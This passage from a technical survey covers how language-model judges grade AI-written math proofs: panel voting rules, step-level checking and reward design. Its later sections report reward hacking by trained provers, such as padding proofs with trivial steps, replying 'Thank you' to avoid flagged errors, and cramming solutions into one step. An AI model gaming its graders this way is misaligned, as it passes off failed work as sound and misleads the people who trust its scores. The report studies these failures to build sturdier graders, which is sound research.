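*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that an NVIDIA team built for the 2026 IMO. The system writes proofs, has a panel judge them, and revises the most promising ones. The team reports that when judges disagreed about a proof, the lowest verdict often pointed to a real gap that the mean obscured. They tried choosing proofs for revision by the fewest zero verdicts instead of the highest mean. After ten rounds, each method had led to an accepted proof for 44 of 51 problems, so they kept the mean for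 choosing revisions. They accepted a proof only when every judge approved it.

### Eight independent judges

Suppose a judge catches a given flaw 40 percent of the time and wrongly fails a correct proof 5 percent of the time. If eight such judges err independently, all eight pass a proof with that flaw with probability 0.6⁸, or 1.7 percent, and a correct proof with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 percent.

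| Rule | Flawed proof passes | Correct proof passes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 95% |
| Majority (at least 5 of 8) | 59% | over 99.9% |
| At least 6 of 8 | 32% | 99% |
| At least 7 of 8 | 11% | 94% |
| Unanimity (8 of 8) | 1.7% | 66% |

The majority rule hardly helps with the flawed proof, because most judges miss the flaw. Adding more judges would make the result worse. With 101 judges, the majority would pass the flawed proof about 98 percent of the time. The mean rule would rank the two proofs correctly, but it would still give the flawed one 0.6 on average, compared with 0.95 for the correct one.

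Suppose that a tenth of flaws are invisible to every judge, and that each judge has a 40 percent chance of catching each of the remaining flaws. If all eight judges must accept a proof for it to pass, then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.017, or 11.5 percent, of flawed proofs pass. With sixteen judges the rate is just over 10 percent, and adding more can't bring it below 10 percent. Going from eight judges to sixteen also cuts the share of correct proofs that pass from 66 percent to 44 percent. The share of flaws that are invisible would grow during training, because a proof with an invisible flaw is rewarded as if it were correct.

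If the judges share errors and all object to the same few correct proofs, a unanimity rule also rejects fewer correct proofs than the calculation for independent judges predicts. Measurements on real panels show both effects.

### Rejecting a proof on a single objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested three ways of applying the unanimity rule:

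- **Simple:** several judges read the whole proof, and one reported error is enough to reject it.
- **Vertical:** a program cuts the proof into pieces of a few lines. Each judge sees the whole proof but checks only one piece.
- **Progressive:** one judge reads the whole proof, then separate judges check its halves, then its quarters, and so on. A proof drops out as soon as a round finds an error. With three rounds, a proof faces at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

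They tested GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad proofs with expert marks, counting only proofs with full marks as correct. With a single reading, the model caught about 66 percent of the flawed proofs and accepted 92 percent of the correct ones. With three rounds of progressive checking, it caught 82 percent of the flawed proofs and accepted 85 percent of the correct ones. On a subset of 300 proofs, adding judges steadily improved the simple version but made almost no difference under majority voting, as in the worked example.

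Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed proofs caught and the share of correct proofs accepted. For GPT-5-mini, it rose from 0.78 with one reading to 0.87 with twelve repeated readings and 0.85 with progressive checking. For the weaker Qwen3-30B, it rose from 0.52 to 0.77 with repeated readings and 0.79 with progressive checking.

The result for twelve readings shows that the judges were far from independent. GPT-5-mini accepted 92 percent of correct proofs in the subset on a single reading, so twelve independent readings would have unanimously accepted only 38 percent of them. Balanced F1 would then have been at most 0.55, even if the panel had caught every flaw. But the readings tended to object to the same proofs, so requiring unanimity rejected far fewer correct proofs than it would have with independent readings.

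Some of the apparent false rejects came from errors in the expert marks. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed samples of proofs that the experts had given full marks but progressive checking had rejected.

| Judge | Rejections reviewed | Found a critical error | Found a minor error | Unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
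| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The measured false-reject rate is therefore probably too high for the three stronger models. For Qwen3-30B, most of the measured false rejections are real errors, so a panel of weak judges that requires unanimous acceptance would discard many sound proofs. The researchers did this review themselves and did not similarly review the proofs that their method accepted.

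In another test, Gemini 3 Pro attempted the 2025 IMO, revising each proof until the checks accepted it. It scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with twelve repeated readings, and 22 with progressive checking, which used a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated readings. These totals come from one attempt at six problems, so the ranking could change if the test were repeated.

### Repeated runs of one trained judge

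Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, applied the simple version to proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Their grader runs one judge eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. They trained the judge from a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs. Its reward depended on both its verdict and whether its explanation matched the experts' analysis. Because most of the annotated proofs were flawed, the judge learned to reject too much. The team corrected this by adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as examples of correct work.

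The table shows the results on 94 proofs that the judge had not seen in training.

| Grader | Flawed proofs caught | Correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one run | 51.6% | 76.1% |
| Trained judge, one run | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| Trained judge, eight runs under unanimity | 85.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.5, one run | 80.0% | 63.2% |

Requiring all eight runs of the trained judge to accept a proof raised the share of flawed proofs caught by eight points and lowered the share of correct proofs accepted by two. Training the judge had raised the share of flaws caught by 25 points, about three times as much. Eight independent judges with the trained judge's single-run rates would have caught almost every flaw but accepted only 19 percent of the correct proofs. The eight runs mostly agreed with one another, so requiring unanimity rejected few additional correct proofs but still missed 15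 percent of the flawed ones.

### Different models and different prompts

Judges on a more varied panel should share fewer errors. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive models from different developers on the same 1,000 proofs. The judges saw a reference solution but no marking scheme, and a proof counted as correct if the experts gave it at least 6 points. Grayzel reports precision and recall, which convert to the following error rates.

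| Grader | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% |
| Majority of the three | 16% | 9% |
| All three | 7% | 22% |

The majority rule's verdicts agreed with the experts' on 86.3 percent of proofs, slightly less than DeepSeek's alone (87.3 percent). Grayzel had expected this rule to work best, with Gemma's leniency and DeepSeek's strictness balancing out. Unanimity reached 87.9 percent, too small a difference from DeepSeek alone to matter. Its benefit was fewer false accepts, which Grayzel confirmed on 600 proofs not used to choose the rule. It was also the steadiest method on repeated runs.

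All three judges passed a flawed proof 7 percent of the time, even though the models came from different developers. That is about 14 times the 0.5 percent expected from these false-accept rates if the judges' errors were independent. The experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges passed.

Naik and colleagues varied the prompt instead of the model. They had noticed that GPT-OSS-120B accepted flawed proofs by repeating the faulty reasoning as if checking it, or by supplying a missing argument itself. They used the coding agent Claude Code to develop prompts that counter these tendencies. One prompt uses the second tendency to expose gaps, by telling the judge to try to repair the proof and to fail any proof that needs concrete repairs.

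GPT-OSS-120B found the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of the twelve resulting prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone. A rule that accepts a proof only if all twelve prompts accept it would therefore reject nearly all the flawed proofs in this sample. But some of the prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs on their own, so the rule would reject at least that share of them.

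They therefore developed a second set for deciding whether to pass a proof. It makes twelve calls. Five use the same general prompt, and seven use specialized prompts that check, for example, each step in turn or the conditions of every theorem used. A proof passes if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it, so five rejections are enough to fail it, even if they all come from the general prompt or all from the specialized ones.

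For GPT-OSS-120B, the ensemble accepted 14 percent of flawed proofs and rejected 14 percent of correct ones. On ProofBench, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares used to compute balanced F1, from 75.5 to 85.2 percent. Two runs of the ensemble also agreed more often than two single calls did. The researchers chose the prompts using GPT-OSS-120B on another dataset, so the gain for a different model on ProofBench is good evidence that the method transfers.

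Repeating the best single prompt twelve times worked less well than combining prompts for different faults, even when the researchers chose the threshold afterwards to favor the repeated prompt. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as the ordinary prompt. The researchers attribute the difference to correlation: when a model's verdict on a proof is uncertain, repeated calls with one prompt fluctuate around the threshold, while different prompts give less correlated votes.

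### The audit of NVIDIA's panel

Moshkov and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of rules for combining verdicts on the same proofs. They had three versions of a large model, Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one they fine-tuned on examples of proofs and verdicts, and one they trained further by reinforcement learning. Their competition panel took eight judgements from each of the last two versions and accepted a proof only if all 16 gave it the full score of 1 on DeepSeekMath-V2's three-level scale.

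The audit used 300 proofs from a trial run on 30 problems: the 25 that the panel had accepted and 275 others with a range of scores. Each version judged every proof eight times. An outside jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the reference marks, and a proof counted as correct only if it got 7 points. The rates below therefore measure disagreement with other models, not with human experts. Brackets give 95 percent intervals.

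| Judges | Passes required | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% (17.9–45.4) | 22.8% (11.0–35.5) |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% (4.7–20.4) | 64.2% (53.8–72.5) |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% (0.6–9.0) | 69.1% (62.1–75.3) |
| General release + fine-tuned | 16 of 16 | 3.4% (0.0–7.3) | 75.6% (67.6–81.7) |
| Reinforcement learning + fine-tuned (the competition panel) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% (0.0–2.7) | 81.3% (75.8–85.0) |
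| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% (0.0–2.7) | 82.9% (77.5–86.7) |
| Competition panel, relaxed | 14 of 16 | 17.0% (6.5–27.9) | 59.4% (48.4–69.0) |
| Competition panel, relaxed further | 12 of 16 | 25.4% (10.5–42.3) | 30.9% (20.0–42.2) |

The sample contains many difficult proofs that had scored well, so these rates would not hold for everything the system wrote, but they do allow a fair comparison between rules. The percentages are based on 123 correct and 177 incorrect proofs. The competition panel accepted 23 of the correct proofs and 2 of the incorrect ones.

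Allowing two dissenting judgements raised those numbers to about 50 correct and 30 incorrect proofs, a gain of 27 correct and 28 incorrect. With independent judges, allowing one dissent in eight seemed worthwhile because a lone objection was often a mistake. But on these harder proofs, the one or two dissenting judgements were often the only ones that identified the flaw.

The audit also shows which judges are worth adding. The fine-tuned version alone accepted eight incorrect proofs. Adding the reinforcement-learning version removed six of them, while adding the general release removed two. Under unanimity, a judge can help only by rejecting a flawed proof that the others accept. The general release rarely does this because it is lenient. It accepted about a third of all the incorrect proofs but six of the eight that the fine-tuned version accepted, which suggests that the two had trouble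 with the same proofs. Adding the general release to the competition panel removed two more proofs, both correct.

The reinforcement-learning version is also strict, and it tended to reject different flawed proofs than the fine-tuned version did. A second judge that rejected exactly the same proofs would add nothing, however strict it was. But the comparison covers only eight proofs, so the difference between six removals and two could be partly luck.

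Moshkov and colleagues could tolerate rejecting 81 percent of correct proofs because rejected proofs stay in the pool, where their system can still revise or submit them. A false accept, by contrast, ends the search with an invalid proof. In training, a rejected correct proof gets no later chance to be accepted, so a rule this strict does more harm there.

### Errors that the whole panel missed

The outside jury withheld full marks from two of the 25 accepted proofs. One got 6 points because of a small formal fault with a quantifier. The other got 0. It wrongly assumed that rearranging the columns of an arrangement would not change the problem, and an explicit counterexample refutes the optimum it claimed to prove. The three versions of Nemotron had given this proof the full score in all 24 of their judgements, so any threshold that rejected it would have rejected every other proof too.

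The three versions share a base model and, unsurprisingly, some errors. A jury of other companies' models did notice this one. But at the 2026 IMO, the jury and the internal panel both scored the system too high, at about 32 points out of 42. The official graders gave it 30, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Since the four complete proofs account for 28 points, the jury and the panel each gave Problems 3 and 6 a total of about four points, twice the official mark.

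Moshkov and colleagues interpret this as a blind spot common to model-based graders. The two-point difference is weaker evidence than the counterexample, because the official graders had marking schemes and the models did not, so some of the difference may come from different standards for partial credit. The competition panel also did not accept either proof unanimously, so the search on both problems continued until the deadline.

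Different models seem especially likely to miss the same kinds of error. Kong and colleagues classified the flawed university-level proofs that two models had accepted, 112 for GPT-5.5 and 251 for the much smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, accounted for 66 percent of GPT-5.5's misses and 61 percent of the smaller model's. Structural faults, such as an incomplete argument, accounted for another 22 and 24 percent. These similar shares suggest that a larger judge has many of the same weaknesses as a smaller one, though they do not show that the two models missed the same proofs.

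### MathArena's jury

The evaluation site MathArena combines the minimum rule with a second round of marking. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used a jury of three models to mark the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and Moshkov and colleagues adopted the procedure for their outside jury:

1. Each judge gives the proof a mark from 0 to 7.
2. If the highest and lowest marks differ by at most two points, the lowest is the final mark.
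3. Otherwise, every judge reads all the first-round assessments and marks the proof again. The lowest of the new marks is final.

For example, marks of 7, 6 and 6 give a final mark of 6, while marks of 7, 7 and 1 lead to a second round. If the third judge then corrects a misunderstanding and raises its mark to 6, the proof gets 6. If it keeps its mark of 1, the proof gets 1, even if the other two judges still disagree. The second round lets a judge withdraw a mistaken objection without letting the majority overrule a correct one. However, the judges are no longer independent, and one may copy another's persuasive but wrong assessment.

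The table gives the marks for three models' proofs after human review, as percentages of the maximum, and how many percentage points higher or lower the jury's and each judge's marks were.

| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | −0.6 | 0 | +6.0 | +11.3 |
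| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | −0.6 | 0 | +11.9 | +19.1 |

The jury stayed within a point of the human marks, while Gemini and Claude gave too much credit to the two weaker sets of proofs, including their own. GPT-5.4 alone was just as close, so the jury only matched its best member, as in Grayzel's test. A jury is still useful when nobody knows in advance which judge will be best, as is usual with a new set of problems. But the human reviewers started from the automatic marks, so the agreement is probably somewhat closer than it would have been with independent marking.

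### Paying for a panel during training

A panel of eight judges can use up to eight times as much compute as one judge on every training attempt. When Moshkov and colleagues trained their prover, each batch contained 2,048 attempts. They used 128 machines to write the proofs, 128 to update the model and 16 to judge the proofs. Making eight times as many judgements at the same speed would have required 128 machines for judging, as many as they used to write the proofs.

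Huang, Tang and colleagues measured prices for GPT-5-mini. The last column applies them to a batch of 1,024 attempts, the size used for QED-Nano.

| Method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof | Cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.78 | $0.006 | $6 |
| Progressive, three rounds | 0.85 | $0.014 | $15 |
| Twelve readings under unanimity | 0.87 | $0.071 | $73 |

Over 1,000 batches, the twelve readings would cost about $73,000, while progressive checking would cost about $15,000 and score only 0.02 lower in balanced F1. The choice of model can affect cost even more than the number of judges. In Grayzel's test, the three inexpensive judges together cost less than a cent per proof, whereas a single judgement from Claude Opus 4.7 cost 16 cents and agreed with the experts no more often.

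Unanimity also allows early stopping, because one rejection settles the verdict. If eight of the judges from the worked example, which catch a flaw 40 percent of the time, run one after another, they make an average of 2.5 judgements for a flawed proof and 6.7 for a correct one. If nine in ten attempts are flawed, the overall average is 2.9 judgements, compared with 8 when every judge runs. Each verdict takes longer, however, than if the judges ran in parallel. The mean rule cannot stop early in this way, since every judgement changes the result.

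In some of their searches, Moshkov and colleagues planned 64 judgements per proof but stopped once eight had fallen short of the full score. This saved computing time and still left several critiques to guide a revision. In one experiment, however, they used only three judgements per proof to choose 32 first attempts to revise. On 44 percent of the problems they checked, this discarded the attempt from which the full system had developed an accepted proof.

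Ospanov and colleagues proposed a way to spend judgements where they are most needed. For each mark from 0 to 7, a model first writes a defence of that mark. The same model then repeatedly picks one of the eight defences and rates how fair it is. The choice follows a standard formula that favours marks with high ratings so far, plus a bonus for those it has rarely examined:

priority of a mark = its average rating + c × √(2 ln t / number of times examined)

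Here t is the number of the current round, and c sets the size of the bonus. Most of the effort therefore goes to plausible marks rather than clearly unsuitable ones. With 16 rounds, the method agreed with expert marks better than a majority vote over 16 separate gradings did. But the defences and the ratings all come from one model, so redistributing the effort would not reveal a flaw that this model cannot detect.

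## Does checking a proof step by step make the grader harder to fool?

A grader that rereads a whole proof tends to miss the same flaws each time, however a team combines the verdicts. Step-by-step checking makes the grader judge every inference separately, so it is less likely to overlook a false claim because the surrounding text reads well. In small tests, this caught some flaws that whole-proof graders missed. But once the step verdicts become the reward, the prover can also exploit how it divides its proof into steps.

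### The right verdict for the wrong reason

First-error localization means naming the earliest step at which a proof becomes unreliable. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the grader reads a proof with numbered steps and answers either "correct" or with the number of the first faulty step. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that the grader correctly classifies as correct or flawed. Exact accuracy also requires the right step number when the proof is flawed.

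Only the first error in a proof counts, because later steps build on it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states formally that if the first few steps of an argument contain an error, so does any longer stretch that begins with them. For example, if step 3 wrongly concludes that n is even and step 5 divides n by two, it is unclear whether step 5 is correct.

Wang, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write proofs for 350 olympiad problems, and experts marked the first faulty step in each of the 197 flawed proofs. GPT-5.4, judging each proof in a single reading, was right about whether the proof was valid 88.3 percent of the time. Its accuracy was only 72.3 percent when rejecting a flawed proof counted as correct only if it also named the first faulty step. These figures imply that it rejected 189 of the flawed proofs but named the wrong step in 56 of those 189, or 30 percent.

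A grader can reject a flawed proof without identifying the real error, because of a harmless omission, a consequence of that error, or a general suspicion. A grader that failed every proof without reading it would have 56 percent binary accuracy on this set. The reason for a rejection matters in training because, if the grader objects to a skipped calculation and overlooks a false lemma, a prover that learns to write out the calculation may get the lemma accepted.

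Kong and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared graders' explanations with the experts' analyses of 888 university-level proofs. GPT-5.5 caught 73 percent of the flawed proofs when only the verdict had to be right, but 55 percent when the explanation did too. The average drop across eleven model configurations was 12.3 points. They also trained graders, and one rewarded for both verdict and explanation caught 72 percent of flawed proofs in a held-out test, compared with 67 percent for one rewarded for the verdict alone.

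They also warn against stopping at the first error, because model-written proofs often contain a trivial slip, such as inconsistent notation, before the mistake that ruins the argument. Their experts therefore read the whole proof and marked recoverable errors separately from fatal ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues address this by counting only errors that make the proof unreliable, which leaves the annotators to decide when a gap is serious enough to count.

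### Recording what each step uses

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has the grader expand a proof instead of searching it for mistakes. The grader writes out the missing reasoning for one step at a time and records what supports the step's claim:

- what the step takes from the proof itself, such as an assumption or an earlier lemma
- which outside theorems it uses, with a proof or precise source for each and a check that the theorem applies
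- which routine algebra and logic complete the inference

Every step starts as open. The grader marks it verified when the expansion is complete, or flawed when it identifies a specific false statement or invalid inference. It then re-examines the supposed flaw and reopens the step if the objection concerns only wording or convention. A proof passes only if every step is verified. It fails if the grader confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive rounds.

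Sun tested this on 21 AI-written proofs for First Proof, a collection of research problems contributed by mathematicians. Eleven were valid and ten were flawed. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Grader | Flawed proofs missed (of 10) | Valid proofs stopped (of 11) | Right overall (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, strict prompt | 2 | 3.67 | 15.33 |
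| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Strict step-level verification | 0 | 3 | 18 |

The flawed proofs that GPT-5.4 passed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous. One of them, a proof of Problem 7 by the AI system Aletheia, got past all three simpler graders in every run. Sun's grader caught it because the grader had to find support for each outside result.

Two of the three valid proofs that the grader rejected were solutions to Problem 10. Both divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix described in the problem as positive semidefinite. By definition these entries can be zero, but specialists assume they are positive for matrices of this kind. The third solved Problem 7, which relies on a convention that certain groups are linear. The grader accepted that proof once it had a reference solution.

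The evidence for keeping these records is thin. With them, the grader caught one more flawed proof than when it only checked one sentence at a time, but it also rejected one more valid one. Even a grader that passes a quarter of flawed proofs would have about a 6 percent chance of catching all ten flawed proofs. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when a single prompt asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen the published solutions in training, but the result could also mean that a better prompt works as well as the elaborate procedure.

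### Rewriting the proof into modules

A pseudo-formal proof is a proof in ordinary language, divided into modules that each state their premises, a conclusion and an argument. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use a language model to put existing proofs into this form and then check them:

1. The model rewrites the proof and can compare the result with the original to correct discrepancies.
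2. For each module, it checks whether the argument establishes the conclusion, assuming that the other modules it cites are correct. No chain of citations may lead back to its starting point, which rules out circular arguments.
3. A further call to the model reads all the reported errors and decides which ones count under a chosen standard of strictness.
4. The system repeats the check several times and keeps every error that any run reports.

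In one olympiad proof, an early proposition shows that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma cites it as if it showed that all nonzero elements of the set have the same sign, which does not follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. A reader of the whole proof might remember the proposition only vaguely, but the module for the lemma puts the exact statement next to the argument that misuses it.

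Barkallah and colleagues built a benchmark from the second round of First Proof, in which mathematicians refereed AI-written solutions. They kept the 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 distinct errors. The grader had to locate and describe each error. Recall is the share of the 24 errors that the grader found, and precision is the share of its objections that matched one of those errors.

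In a single run, GPT-5.5 found about 16 of the errors listed from the referees' reports with modules (recall 0.66, precision 0.77) and about 13 when it read the original proofs (recall 0.54, precision 0.76). Repeated runs raised recall with modules to 0.71, or about one more error, but found almost nothing new on the original proofs. Precision tends to fall with more runs, because each run can only add objections. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors and decided which objections matched it, so the scores are not fully independent of the model being tested.

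The cheaper GPT-5.4 mini checked 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. It found more of these errors with modules than without, but it still missed roughly 40 percent of them after eight runs with either method. On competition proofs, it found about 90 percent of the faulty steps with either method, and modules mainly helped by reducing false alarms per proof by 28 percent.

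Grading each original step separately did worse than the full method, whether or not the grader saw the rest of the proof, so splitting the proof was not enough to get these gains. Rewriting the proof into modules and grading them all in one call did better than grading the original proof, so stating the premises explicitly seems to help on its own.

Wang, Wu and colleagues found that breaking proof steps into smaller inferences helps a weak grader most. Their full method adds evidence from Lean. Without it, reviewing small inferences raised the exact accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 53.7 to 71.1 percent, but that of GPT-5.4 only from 72.3 to 73.4 percent. The larger gain for the weaker grader could matter in training, where teams often use a small grader to save money.

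Rewriting a proof can also change it. Two experts audited 50 of the decompositions by Wang, Wu and colleagues and concluded that 43 preserved the first error in the original proof. If a rewriting model repairs a gap, the grader may accept a flawed proof, and a prover could learn to write vaguely so that the rewriting model repairs its gaps. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training provers to write in modules from the start, which would remove the need for rewriting.

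### Scores on step-level benchmarks

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that three leading models had written for 80 recent, mostly open-ended competition problems. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 as incorrect. They counted a step as incorrect if it was wrong, lacked sufficient justification, or depended on an earlier mistake.

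GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7 percent on whole solutions, but only 70.6 percent when asked for the first faulty step. When it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one marked incorrect, the score rose to 76.7 percent. Weak graders marked almost every step as correct. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced F1 on single steps from 59.7 to 70.9, but a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort readings made almost no difference. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) also found that voting catches few additional errors on this benchmark.

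Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report more recent scores in *LeanPRM*. They tested models on *Hard2Verify*, PRMBench (where errors were planted in correct solutions) and LeanPRM-Bench (their own set of 200 proofs). The columns give balanced accuracy on the verdict, accuracy in naming the first faulty step, and the share of proofs on which the grader labelled every step correctly.

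| Grader | *Hard2Verify*, verdict | PRMBench, first faulty step | LeanPRM-Bench, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 48.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 47.1 | 75.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 48.6 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on their data | 72.8 | 47.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.1 | 42.5 | 48.2 |

GPT-5's older score of 89.7 came from a different prompt, so the table does not show that graders have become worse. All four commercial models scored within 1.5 points of each other on PRMBench, which may reflect the benchmark's labels more than the models' ability. They also disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. The models may share a weakness, or the labels may be wrong. In an audit of the data before final filtering, Claude Opus 5 judged 26 of 60 supposedly faulty steps to be sound, even though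 they came from the two largest classes of mathematical error.

The small Qwen model improved so much partly because its training reward ruled out the habit of passing everything. For a flawed proof, the main part of the reward is a product:

share of sound steps labelled sound × share of faulty steps labelled faulty

Calling every step sound makes the second factor zero. If the proof starts with at least one sound step, calling every step faulty makes the first factor zero.

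### From step verdicts to a reward

Training a prover on step verdicts requires turning them into a reward. Suppose a grader gives each step 1 if it follows from what comes before and 0 otherwise. In a five-step proof, the prover invents a lemma in step 3 and reasons correctly from it, so the steps score 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The prover then adds five safe steps at the start that restate the problem and some definitions.

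| Proof | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Share of steps before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, five steps | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed, five steps | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Flawed, with five safe steps added | 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |

Summing the step scores gives the padded flawed proof almost twice the reward of the correct one. The mean score and the share of steps before the first error can never give it a higher reward than the correct proof, but padding still raises both. Only the minimum score is unaffected by padding, because extra sound steps cannot improve the worst one.

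*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models increased their summed step rewards by padding solutions with repeated, unnecessary steps. One remedy gave most steps zero reward and penalized only poor steps. Another rewarded the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so that most terms cancelled in the sum.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared training on the sum of step scores with training on the minimum, using problems with a final answer. A seven-billion-parameter model scored each step. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the sum, it collapsed at training step 25. It had learned to write the planning steps that usually scored well without solving the problem. By training step 80, its average benchmark score was about 30, below the 39.5 it had before training. With the minimum, its best saved version reached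 49.3, slightly better than the 48.3 from training on final answers alone.

But the minimum only delayed exploitation. Around training step 270, the step reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you", in which the step grader found no error. In a variant with a different baseline for the advantage, the model put its whole solution into one step. Using an answer key for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3. A team training a prover has no such key, so it needs a separate check that the text proves the required statement.

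Using the lowest step score as the proof's score can also discourage detail. If the grader wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound steps, independently of each other, a correct five-step proof passes 90 percent of the time and a correct 30-step proof only 55 percent. A prover would then do better to write fewer, larger steps.

Giving credit up to the first error lets training reward the correct steps in a failed attempt. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 88 percent of 3,000 incorrect solutions began with at least one correct step. Their method gives every word of a correct solution a value of 1. In an incorrect solution, the words before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the mean for the group of solutions from these values, so a good opening can become more likely while the error that follows becomes less likely. The table shows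 average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Final answer plus mean step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Share of steps before the first error | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| Fixed credit for the opening | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

At first, the model exploited the fixed credit too, by splitting a large faulty step into many small ones so that more of its text came before the error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the last part of the opening, and the results in the table include this change.

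Rewarding a good opening can also teach a model not to finish. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this kind of partial credit on agents that act in simulated environments. The credit raised success by 3.2 points where the goal was an ordered chain of actions. In a shopping task, the score fell by 42 points because agents earned credit for browsing without making a purchase. In a search task, success fell to zero, and 96 percent of attempts never gave an answer. A proof is closer to an ordered chain, but a prover could likewise write a sound introduction and avoid the difficult claim. None of these experiments trained a model on written proofs, so we don't yet know how well the rules work there.

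### Omissions, step boundaries and false alarms

A proof by cases can leave out a case even if every step in it is sound. One solution in *Hard2Verify* never considers the case where a certain integer is even, but the grader Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. It also accepted a step in another solution that stated a general identity after checking it for a single input. A step grader has to check whether anything is missing from the proof, as well as whether each sentence follows.

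Modules help expose missing cases, because the module for the theorem has to derive the full statement from the lemmas, and a missing case should leave a gap there. For research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues also check separately that the theorem matches the assigned problem, since a prover could otherwise write a flawless proof of an easier statement.

The results also depend on where one step ends and the next begins. When Wang, Wu and colleagues had their system judge the original numbered steps instead of smaller inferences, and kept the rest of it the same, GPT-5.4's exact accuracy fell from 81.4 to 60.9 percent. That is lower than its accuracy when it simply read the whole proof, perhaps because one numbered step often contains several inferences. A prover that numbers its own steps can exploit this weakness, so it is safer for the grading system to divide the proof.

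A grader that requires every step to pass is also more likely to reject correct proofs that rely on unstated conventions. *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on lemmas from recent research, found that such a rule rejected proofs over imprecisions that people would consider insignificant. Even when grading whole proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct ones in the study by Kong and colleagues, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like customary omissions or notation.

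One response is to check the objections as well as the proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) does this with an error validator, and compares methods at the same limit on wrongly rejected correct proofs. With GPT-OSS-120B and a limit of 5 percent, a single judge caught 54 percent of the flawed solutions in *Hard2Verify*, voting caught 69 percent, and the system with the validator caught 85 percent. On research-level proofs from First Proof, the single judge could meet the limit only by passing every proof. Voting caught 36 percent of the flawed proofs, and the system with the validator caught 58 percent.

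## What do proof assistants and other tools add to the marking of informal proofs?

A language model that grades a proof step by step still has to decide whether each step is true, and a program can do this better for some steps. In hybrid grading, the model picks out a claim from the proof, a tool tests it, and the model uses the result as evidence when it assigns the mark.

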